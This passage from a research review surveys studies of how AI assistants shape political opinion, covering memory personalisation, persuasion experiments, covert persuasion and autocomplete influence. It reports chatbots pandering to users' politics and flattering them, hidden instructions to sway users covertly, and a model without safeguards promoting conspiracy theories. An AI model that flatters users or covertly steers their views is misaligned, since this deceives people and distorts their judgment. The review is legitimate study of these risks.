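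If the answers given to a Democrat and a Republican each shifted by the average amount, they would end up about 0.2 SD further apart, which is less than a fifth of a point and would be hard for a reader to notice. Individual answers sometimes changed much more. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about the price of prescription drugs got an answer rated −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on, so memory moved the answer towards the user and also made it more neutral.

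The judges found outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The sources and tone hardly differed between settings, so the slant seems to come from what an answer emphasises.

Chatbots seem less restrained in other reporting. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports that chatbots were recommending candidates before the midterms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat named Taylor who asked Claude for links to progressive groups and for help with strategic voting. She wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman. These reports don't contradict the Princeton result, because Taylor used a different assistant and had explained whom she wanted to defeat.

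The Princeton analysis is preliminary and measures only the effect of memory. With memory off, a model often still has access to a user's full name and approximate location, so the answers used for comparison may already be somewhat personalised. Political scientists wrote the questions, whereas ordinary users write their own, and their wording may reveal more about their politics than a stored memory does.

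### Chatbots that agree

*AI Pandering* (2026) examined how chatbots respond when a user's politics show in the conversation itself. The researchers had language models pose as users with different political views and talk to ChatGPT and Grok over several turns about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but the chatbots still recommended different news sources to users with different politics and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. In 60% to 90% of conversations, the chatbot's position moved towards the user's initial one. The effect appeared quickly and was strongest for users with extreme views. The chatbots sometimes encouraged these users to take real-world action.

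For *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Agreeable chatbots made people more extreme in their attitudes and too sure of themselves. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, people enjoyed these chatbots because they felt validated. Rathje and colleagues warn that people's "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI" could create echo chambers.

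Users' failure to notice that an assistant agrees with everybody matters for which opinions the public considers reasonable. Someone who knows about this habit has little reason to treat the assistant's agreement as a sign that their view is sensible, but someone who takes the assistant for a neutral judge might well do so, and might then voice the view with more confidence than people around them think it deserves.

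These experiments show how an agreeable chatbot affects people, but not how agreeable ordinary chatbots are. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. The study was about people's own conduct, though, and a company may well train its model to be more careful about abortion than about a quarrel with a flatmate.

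Personalisation may also matter less than repeated use. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a profile of the user from a survey, and some had neither. Repeated conversations affected how competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. If the same is true of politics, regular users may come to trust an assistant that gives everybody the same answer about as much as one that adapts to them.

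### Why the two audits seem so far apart

The Princeton figure of 0.10 SD is the average size of a shift, while the figure of 60–90% of conversations in *AI Pandering* is how often a shift occurred. A shift can be very small and still occur very often. If an answer moves 0.2 SD towards the user in 80 of 100 conversations and 0.3 SD away in the other 20, the average shift is (80 × 0.2 − 20 × 0.3) ÷ 100, or 0.10 SD towards the user. A paper could report that result as an average shift of 0.10 SD or as pandering in 80% of conversations.

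The real effect was probably larger in the simulated conversations all the same, because almost everything about them invited agreement.

| | Princeton audit | *AI Pandering* |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | 160 real users | Language models playing users |
| Where the user's politics showed | Earlier conversations, if at all | The conversation itself |
| Form | Set questions | Several turns of discussion |
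| Subject | Candidates, the administration, voting, local election news | Immigration, election integrity, vaccine safety |
| Comparison | The same user with memory off | Users with different politics |

The second row probably matters most. A user's past chats may be about recipes and spreadsheets, which give the memory no politics to draw on, while a simulated user who spends five messages complaining about immigrants gives the model plenty to agree with. The simulated users may also have been more consistent and more partisan than real people, a weakness they share with those in the *Financial Times* test. A company also has stronger reasons to make its chatbot careful when somebody asks how to vote in a Senate race than when somebody complains about vaccines.

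So the Princeton result is the better estimate of how memory affects answers to a plainly worded question about an election. We can infer little from it about a user who argues with a chatbot for half an hour.

### One acceptable range or several

If AI assistants give everyone much the same answer, the range of opinions the public considers reasonable will probably narrow around the positions in that answer, or shift if the answer favours one side. If assistants agree with each user, people across the political spectrum will probably feel more comfortable with their own views, and the range is likely to widen or split.

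In the high street example, positions run from 1, a ban on cars in the whole town centre, to 5, more parking. Suppose each resident considers a position reasonable if it is within one step of the assistant's answer to them. The assistant might answer 3 to everybody, give each resident their own position, or give each a position halfway between 3 and their own.

| Position | Residents who hold it | Find it reasonable if everyone gets 3 | If the answer is halfway | If the assistant agrees with each user |
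|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 35 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 25 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| 4 | 30 | 100 | 65 | 65 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 40 |

If the assistant gives everyone the same answer, all the residents agree about what is reasonable, and 25 of them find that their own view isn't. If it agrees with whoever is asking, every resident thinks their own view is reasonable, but no position is reasonable to everybody. The range of reasonable opinion could then be called either wider or split, because at the next public meeting people at both ends will speak more freely and many listeners will think they have gone too far.

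The halfway case can reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. In the *Financial Times* test, chatbots drew simulated users away from the extremes, while in *AI Pandering* they moved towards the user. On a scale with its centre at 3, a chatbot that answers 2 to somebody at position 1 has moved towards the user, but its answer is still closer to the centre than the user is.

There is decent evidence that people get similar answers. Assistants from rival companies tend to favour the same positions and miss the same views. Most chatbot users use ChatGPT, and its memory changed the slant of its election answers very little. The evidence that assistants agree with the user is strongest for longer conversations where the user's opinion is obvious, and it comes mostly from simulated users and from chatbots that were agreeable in an experiment. People therefore probably get similar answers to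 short factual questions, which seem to be most of what they ask about elections. Politics may also be a small part of what people discuss with assistants, since a set political topic seldom came up in an eight-week experiment described in the next section.

People who get the same answer from an assistant don't necessarily know that others got it too. Pew's February survey found that 87% of Americans had heard at least a little about chatbots, so most people can guess that some of their neighbours use one. They have much less reason to assume that those neighbours asked about the high street and got the same reply. Trust is also low. In AP-NORC's poll, 7% of adults had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in what chatbots say about the government, the lowest share for any of the 15 sources listed. Only 9% were very likely to accept a claim as factual because an AI had verified it. For now,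 a resident who cited an assistant at the meeting would get less protection from it than from citing the local paper.

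## What happens when an AI assistant argues a case

An AI assistant may change the minds of people who would never cite one in public. The fifth premise is that AI answers change either people's opinions or their beliefs about what others think, and researchers have tested the first possibility far more than the second. In most of their experiments, they pay people to discuss a political topic with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. This is overt persuasion, in which the assistant openly argues for one side of a set topic. Few people use assistants this way, but the experiments show how much such a conversation can change someone's opinion.

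### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. British adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 language models, giving 76,977 responses in total. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) puts the number of participants at a little over 42,000, so many must have taken part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. They ended up agreeing about 10 points more than a control group did. On the town's five-position scale for the high street, the same change would move the average by 0.4 of a position, or a third of a standard deviation.

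Reading a 200-word message written by GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by 6.1 points, and talking to the same model shifted them about 3 points more than the message did. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers also compared versions of the models and their instructions to see what made them more persuasive.

| Change to the model | Gain in persuasion (points) |
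|---|---|
| A newer GPT-4o of about the same size, with different later training | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The last row shows that personalizing the arguments never added more than 1 point, even though the models received the user's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and party as well. This is evidence against the common fear that AI will find an argument each person can't resist.

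Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim, but the settings that produced the most claims also tended to produce the least accurate ones. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of settings would move people by 15.9 points, with 30% of its claims inaccurate. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to be what persuades people. A model instructed to make things up was no more persuasive than one simply instructed to use information, so the errors look like a by-product of making more claims.

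The value of factual argument may depend on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and reused the *Science* study's instruction to use information. The instruction made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20 percentage points to 11. In the conversations, citing sources and numbers had no clear relationship with how far people's views moved, while suggesting an action, such as calling a representative, had the strongest relationship. These are correlations, and a chatbot may be more likely to suggest action to someone who is already being persuaded.

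### Debaters, canvassers and advertisements

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used 18,978 text conversations, most about ten British policy proposals, to test whether skilled people could be as persuasive as AI. Nobody told the people reading the arguments whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
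|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters worked under favourable conditions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. To prepare for the rematch, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

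AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it did only as well as the coached debaters. Whether people felt their partner had made things up was also almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation.

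Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026 the researchers followed up with 2,782 of the people who had discussed policies, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Talking to AI also led people to give about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, compared with about 7 pence more for professional canvassers, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. The effects of one conversation therefore give little support to the sixth premise, that changes last or grow.

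Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with political campaign videos. A video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees charged to state residents by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. The video on the minimum wage failed to load, so the researchers used the result of an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the samples. In that comparison, the effect was 5.9 points for the video and 13.6 for the chatbots.

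The comparison is fair per person but not per minute of the audience's time, because people had to read the typical chatbot's 614 words and reply. The models were also more persuasive when arguing for the liberal side of both issues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opponents of these policies by 26 points and supporters by 12. The two sides were argued to different audiences, so this difference could be due to the people as easily as the models.

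An advertisement also reaches people who never asked for it. Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. He cites an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A chatbot's arguments cost almost nothing to produce, so most of that money presumably goes toward finding people who will listen.

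### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether an assistant that people already use every day could persuade them about something they had not asked about.

They built a chatbot much like the commercial ones, with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. For four weeks participants simply got used to it, planning trips and checking facts. The researchers then divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups for the next eight weeks:

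1. 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.
2. 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant.
3. 632 people also used the ordinary assistant, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of basic income.

The hidden instruction let the assistant add a sentence or two about basic income, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation. The researchers picked this subject because few Americans have firm views on it and many everyday topics lead to it. They also paid people to have at least ten conversations a week.

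Even so, after five weeks only a third of the first group had come across the subject. The researchers then added an economics story and some suggested topics to everyone's home screen, and the share reached 60% by the end. Basic income came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single overt conversation moved it by 0.36. In the high street example, about 4 residents in 100 would move one step after the covert arguments, and about 44 would after the overt conversation. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point and the overt conversation by 21. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance, and the shift of 0.034 standard deviations is only just statistically significant.

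The first group was slightly more likely than the second to say that the assistant was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. But both groups trusted it equally and sent it about the same number of messages. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company can't easily persuade users both effectively and secretly. Persuasive conversations rarely arise on their own, and a company that forced more of them would be easier to catch.

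### Is opportunity the limit?

Even the people whom the covert arguments did reach moved far less than those who had the overt conversation, so a lack of openings isn't the whole explanation.

| Who | Effect on opinion (SD) |
|---|---|
| People who had just had one overt conversation | 0.36 |
| People the covert arguments reached, with an opening for the subject in the day before the survey | 0.14 |
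| Everyone the covert arguments reached | 0.068 |
| Everyone with the covert assistant | 0.034 |

"Reached" means that the assistant argued its assigned side at least once, as it did with about half of those who answered the final survey. Going down the table, the effect falls by more than half, then by half, then by half again. The first drop suggests that a passing remark is weak even when it is recent, the second that its effect fades, and the third that half the users never get one. The second row is the least reliable, because people's own habits determined who was in it and the estimate is imprecise. Still, lack of opportunity explains only the third drop. More opportunity didn't help much either. The third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings got more than twice as many covert arguments as the bottom third, but their opinions shifted no more.

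Velez and colleagues accept that both problems matter and think brevity is one reason the remarks were weak. The sentences about basic income totaled a median of 54 words in covert conversations and 212 in overt ones. This difference affects how far the result applies to ordinary assistants, because a model that leans one way from its training hasn't been instructed to be brief or to wait for a natural opening. If someone asks it about basic income, it gives a full answer that reflects its slant.

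A pilot on the same platform is closer to that situation. For about a week in July, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with the assistant. It had a hidden instruction to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health, and it gave the other half a balanced account. The one-sided assistant moved opinions by 0.17 SD, about half the effect of the overt conversation about basic income. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks and had almost disappeared after nine. An undeclared slant can therefore shift opinions reasonably well when the user is already discussing the subject.

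People do not often bring up politics. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, according to an Anthropic analysis cited in the paper. An assistant with a general political lean would have far more chances to persuade than one that tried to change minds only about basic income. But those chances would be spread over dozens of issues, so the amount of persuasion on any one of them might still be small.

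The choice of issue probably inflated the experiment's effect. Politicians from both parties have supported ideas like basic income, and Velez and colleagues would expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue. They may be right, but the chatbots in the comparison with campaign advertisements moved people a good deal on immigration, a well-known issue, so polarisation may mostly reduce the effect of passing remarks.

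An assistant can also influence people without being instructed to persuade them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and supporting public policies. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 SD closer together than those who had no chat. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected them to move apart. People seem to have discounted the chatbot's flattery while still using the information it gave them. Most of the tasks were economic choices on which political parties take no position, so the effect on political opinions might be different,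 but the result is a reason to doubt that a mildly agreeable assistant necessarily makes people's views more extreme.

### Changing what people would post

All these studies of opinion asked people what they privately think, and not what they would say in front of others.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued either for or against the theory. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The standard version of GPT-4o was about as persuasive as this one in both directions. Debunking was no more effective on average than promoting the theory, although it produced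 more of the very large changes in belief.

GPT-4o was less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when it was instructed to use only accurate arguments. Promotion then raised belief by just 4.6 points, while debunking worked nearly as well as before. When a second chatbot corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When told to promote the theory, Claude, Grok and Gemini raised belief by 16 to 23 points, but the share who would post in favour rose by only 4 to 9 percentage points, and none of those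 increases was clearly more than chance. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories despite being told to promote them.

The size of this gap depends on whether one counts conversations in which the models didn't follow instructions. Costello and colleagues report that debunking changed posts 28 times as much as promotion did across all conversations, but about three times as much in those where the models followed instructions. The second figure is the better measure of how people respond to an argument.

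Their explanation is that people are careful about sharing things that may be false, partly because it can damage their reputation. This fits the model of dissent described earlier. The chatbot's arguments made speaking more satisfying by making the theory seem truer, but did little to reduce the stigma of openly believing it. Most conspiracy theories are already outside the range of acceptable opinion, and a private conversation with a chatbot didn't change that.

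On average, debunking made people less willing to share the theory even when it had not reduced their belief in it. The gap in willingness to share between debunking and promotion was just as large among people whose belief had not moved in the chatbot's direction. They may have learned that the theory was easy to attack and that they would look foolish defending it. That is welcome when the theory is that the government controls people with chemical trails from aeroplanes. But if the same thing happened with an unpopular but reasonable opinion, an assistant could make people quieter without changing their minds. Nobody has shown that this happens, and the participants were only imagining a post, minutes after the conversation.

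A second experiment measured whether people would take a real public action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Only people who entered their name and email address on a separate website counted as having signed. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

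Across the different models and strategies, how much a chatbot changed people's opinion of a petition was essentially uncorrelated with how many people it got to sign. Information worked best for changing opinions and worst for collecting signatures. This seems to be because opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. Those signers resemble the public donors in Pittsburgh, who had already been willing to give in private. But a chatbot had asked the signers directly, and they may have signed without any change in their idea of what others would think.

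### Persuaded, but still embarrassed

Persuasion and a change in the acceptable range are therefore different outcomes, and either can happen alone. Suppose an assistant convinces a resident that cars should be banned from the whole town centre. If she still expects her neighbours to laugh at the idea, the ban has gained a private supporter but the acceptable range hasn't changed. Her brother reads the same arguments and isn't convinced, but he no longer thinks that only a crank could believe them, so he will be less inclined to laugh when someone proposes a ban. A survey of private opinion on the ban would record her change of mind but miss his, even though his makes the ban easier to propose.

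The field experiment on basic income would have missed people like the brother, because all three of its questions were about whether the participant supported a guaranteed income. None were about what other people think or which positions a reasonable person could hold. The small effect on private opinion is good evidence that stray remarks don't persuade many people, but it doesn't show whether hearing about basic income now and then, in conversations about rent or redundancy, makes the idea seem more normal.

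The social media pilot included one question about other people's opinions: whether scientists agree that social media harms mental health. The one-sided assistant lowered agreement with this by 0.19 SD. The effect was still about 0.1 SD eight weeks later, and it lasted longer than the effect on any other question. Support for banning under-16s from social media did not measurably change. People's perception of expert opinion thus shifted more than their view of the policy, just as perceived norms shifted more than personal beliefs in the Rwandan radio experiment.

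One question from an unregistered pilot is weak evidence. Someone can also think that experts are divided without expecting their neighbours to be more accepting of their views. But believing that experts disagree gives a person an excuse to take either side, and an assistant's answers could change this belief quite easily, since people often ask assistants what the evidence shows.

Whether such a change spreads from one person to a whole town may depend on who knows about it. *Perceived Social Norms and Information Disclosure* (2026) presents a model in which a public message about what is appropriate changes perceived norms more than a private one does. This matches the results from the loudspeaker and the CD in Oaxaca. The brother talks to his assistant in private, so he doesn't know whether anyone else in town has stopped laughing.

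## Influence from summaries and writing suggestions

People use AI assistants to summarise disputes, finish sentences, and talk subjects through before discussing them with someone else, but few ask an assistant to argue with them. If these uses change their opinions, this is incidental influence, because they didn't ask to be persuaded.

Suppose the town closed its high street to cars for a month last year. Shop takings fell by 4%, and the number of people injured by traffic fell from three the month before to zero. An accurate summary could lead with either fact, and the choice would affect a newcomer's impression of the closure. If a resident begins an email to the council with "I think the closure", an assistant might suggest "was hard on local businesses", and the resident might press a key to accept it. Another resident might ask a chatbot about the closure before the public meeting,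 then make its points there as her own. Summaries probably mainly affect what people privately think, while writing suggestions and borrowed arguments also affect what other people read and hear.

### What a summary emphasises

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Yale experiment in which 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 people stopped work for several days, and a series of student protests in 1968 that demanded courses on the history and culture of students of colour. Each participant got one of four versions at random: Wikipedia's account, one that GPT-4o wrote in the role of a historian and teacher, one that it wrote with a deliberately liberal framing, or one that it wrote with a deliberately conservative framing. The AI versions kept to the facts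 but differed in emphasis. After each account, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether school and university courses should promote social justice.

| Version | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
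| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

In the high street example, 0.14 SD is about 17 of the 100 residents moving one step.

The liberal framing moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by roughly 0.2 points each. The conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives. The default version is closest to what an ordinary user would see, but its result is the least certain. It moved the sample as a whole but had no statistically significant effect within any of the three groups. This could be because smaller groups give less precise estimates, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each group.

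The experiment also compared GPT-4o's account with Wikipedia's, which may have its own slant, so the results can't show that GPT-4o's account was to the left of a neutral one. Shu and colleagues did find that GPT-4o tended to frame many similar events in liberal terms, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots. Newer models may do this more or less than GPT-4o.

Daniel Karell, the senior researcher, had half expected to find no effect. He told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that the summaries probably influenced people because few knew about the events, and that accounts of the September 11 attacks probably would not have. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* describes another experiment, which tested slanted AI search answers about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. The slant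 strongly affected people's attitudes, and a flattering tone had a smaller, separate effect. People who had already heard of the system were harder to sway, which fits Karell's explanation.

Incidental influence is therefore likely to be greatest on new or obscure questions. Hardly anyone needs a summary to form an opinion on abortion, but an AI summary might be the first thing a resident reads about a proposal to build flats on the town's football ground. At that stage, residents have also not yet settled which positions sound reasonable.

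### When an assistant finishes the sentence

Earlier research had suggested that a biased writing assistant could affect people's film and restaurant reviews. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether one could also change opinions on a public issue. In the study, 1,506 people in the United States wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others used an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. When a writer paused, the assistant suggested text that they could accept word by word. Other people then judged the opinions in each post, and the writers answered a survey about their own opinions.

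The suggestions moved the posts by 0.5 standard deviations (SD) and the survey answers by about 0.2 SD. In the survey, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. People who finished quickly were influenced most, so some of the effect on the posts came from convenience. But participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text, and the posts of those who took four to six minutes still moved by 0.34 SD. Anyone judging opinion from these posts would have overestimated how much the writers' views had changed.

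Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci at Cornell University, published a larger study in *Science Advances* in March 2026. It consisted of two experiments with 2,582 people (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some got suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, those who got suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone. The list had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions can't explain the whole shift.

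In the second experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, took the liberal side on some topics and the conservative side on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a writer typed "In my view" and the assistant suggested arguing that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who wrote with the assistant again moved from their earlier opinions towards its side, while those who wrote alone did not.

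About 30% of the people shown suggestions in the first experiment accepted none of them, and their opinions shifted too. This group was self-selected, but it probably included many opponents of testing, because people who disagreed with the assistant in the 2023 experiment accepted fewer suggestions. That would have made a shift towards testing harder to detect.

One explanation is that people can reject a suggested sentence but still write about its topic. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people while showing them replays of their own writing sessions, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. The suggestions typically appeared after a two-second pause, often before writers had worked out what they wanted to say. Writers then focused on deciding whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of coming up with their own point. Topics from the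 suggestions tended to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for accepted text. Some of this link may come from writers influencing the suggestions, because a model bases them on what the writer has already typed.

Bhat and colleagues compare this to agenda-setting, the power of news media to influence which subjects people think about. A resident writing about the football ground might reject every sentence an assistant suggests about green space and still write a letter about green space that never mentions the sewers. The writers in the interviews felt fully in control because they could always edit the text.

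### Why the warnings failed

In the second *Science Advances* experiment, the researchers warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift, which surprised Williams-Ceci because similar warnings have helped people resist misinformation. About three quarters of the people with an assistant had called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News.

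Warnings seem to work better in conversation. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers led people to see a chatbot as politically biased before it tried to correct their misconceptions. The chatbot then persuaded them less, and the more strongly primed group rated it 0.31 SD less persuasive. People may find it easier to discount someone else's argument than a sentence they are considering for their own essay. Dolan reports that the Cornell researchers now wonder whether a warning has to appear beside each suggestion.

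Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. The experiments are a better guide to what a company could do on purpose than to what an email program does now. Jakesch and colleagues found that GPT-3 began to follow the writer's opinion when the writer argued strongly for the other side, so they had to insert a hidden reminder just before the writer's latest sentence to keep the suggestions on their assigned side. An ordinary writing assistant has no such reminder, so its suggestions will more often follow the writer's opinion. It may still have a slant, and some models change the stance of posts they are asked only to polish.

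### Talking to a chatbot before talking to people

People can also bring an assistant's influence into a discussion that the assistant takes no part in. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 students discussed whether economic growth helps to protect the environment, first with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 and then by text with a research assistant. Depending on the group, the chatbot opposed whatever the student said, supported it, or gave one argument for each side. The research assistant followed a script, disagreeing with every student and gradually working towards a consensus.

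| Chatbot | Students who changed their stance | Trust in the chatbot (1 to 7) | Exchanges in which students agreed with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 31% | 5.5 | 39% |
| Opposing | 59% | 4.6 | 31% |
| Supporting | 33% | 5.2 | 49% |

The opposing chatbot changed the most minds, although students trusted it least. In the first column, only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots is statistically significant. Moving from agreement to "I am not sure" counted as a change. There was no group without a chatbot, so it is unclear how many students would have changed their stance just by thinking about the question for longer.

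The last column shows that students whose chatbot praised their arguments were the most willing to agree with a person who kept contradicting them. This is more surprising, since praise might be expected to make people stubborn. Song and colleagues suggest that the students had picked up the chatbot's agreeable manner. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the supporting and opposing chatbots was significant. That result is also weaker than it looks, because the test treated 502 exchanges from 83 people as separate observations.

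The coding recorded whether students agreed, but not whether they repeated the chatbot's arguments. *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* comes closer to testing that. In two experiments on a simulated social media site, people who saw an AI summary of a discussion wrote comments closer in meaning to the summary. Their comments were also higher quality, though they engaged less with the discussion. If the summary of a thread about the football ground left out the sewers, fewer people might bring them up, and later readers would have less reason to think anybody cared about them.

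### Does an assistant's wording look like the normal view?

These studies measured different things, and only some of them bear on what people would say in public.

| Study | What it measured |
|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues, summaries | Private opinion |
| Jakesch and colleagues, writing suggestions | Voiced opinion in posts, private opinion in a survey |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, writing suggestions | Private opinion, after people had written an essay |
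| Song and colleagues, preparation for a discussion | Voiced opinion |

Going by their published descriptions, none of these studies included questions about what participants thought other people believed or would tolerate. The range of opinions the public considers reasonable depends on those beliefs, so the argument that AI assistants could shift that range lacks evidence on this point.

An assistant's wording could plausibly affect people's beliefs about what others think. People know that autocomplete predicts likely words, so a suggested sentence may look like what most people would write. Jakesch and colleagues considered whether their participants had gone along with the suggestions to meet somebody's expectations. Even among participants whom the assistant contradicted, only 15% said that it lacked knowledge or expertise, but participants' comments gave no sign that they felt obliged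 to comply. Someone can also think that an assistant is well informed without thinking that it reflects what most people think.

The closest thing to direct evidence is the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann. After each decision, participants guessed what share of the others had chosen above a certain point, and could win 25 cents for guessing within five percentage points. The guesses of people who had leaned in opposite directions were 0.11 SD closer together among those who had talked to the ordinary chatbot than among those who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann infer that people treated the chatbot as a source of information about what others would choose.

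The false consensus effect could also explain this result. Participants' own choices converged by 0.22 SD, twice as much as their estimates of others' choices, and people who change their minds may assume that others decided the same way. In the Sky News experiment, estimates of public support rose even where agreement did not, which largely ruled out this explanation. In this study, choices and estimates moved together, and most of the tasks were economic choices that people would not be embarrassed to discuss.

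There is firmer evidence that AI can change what people expect of one another in a game. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly but not when acting selfishly or altruistically* reports that people who had played a cooperation game with fair AI agents gave higher estimates of how often other participants cooperate than any other group, including people who had played with humans. These participants, too, could earn a bonus for guessing correctly. Their estimates reflect a descriptive norm about how people behave in a game, not about which opinions they hold.

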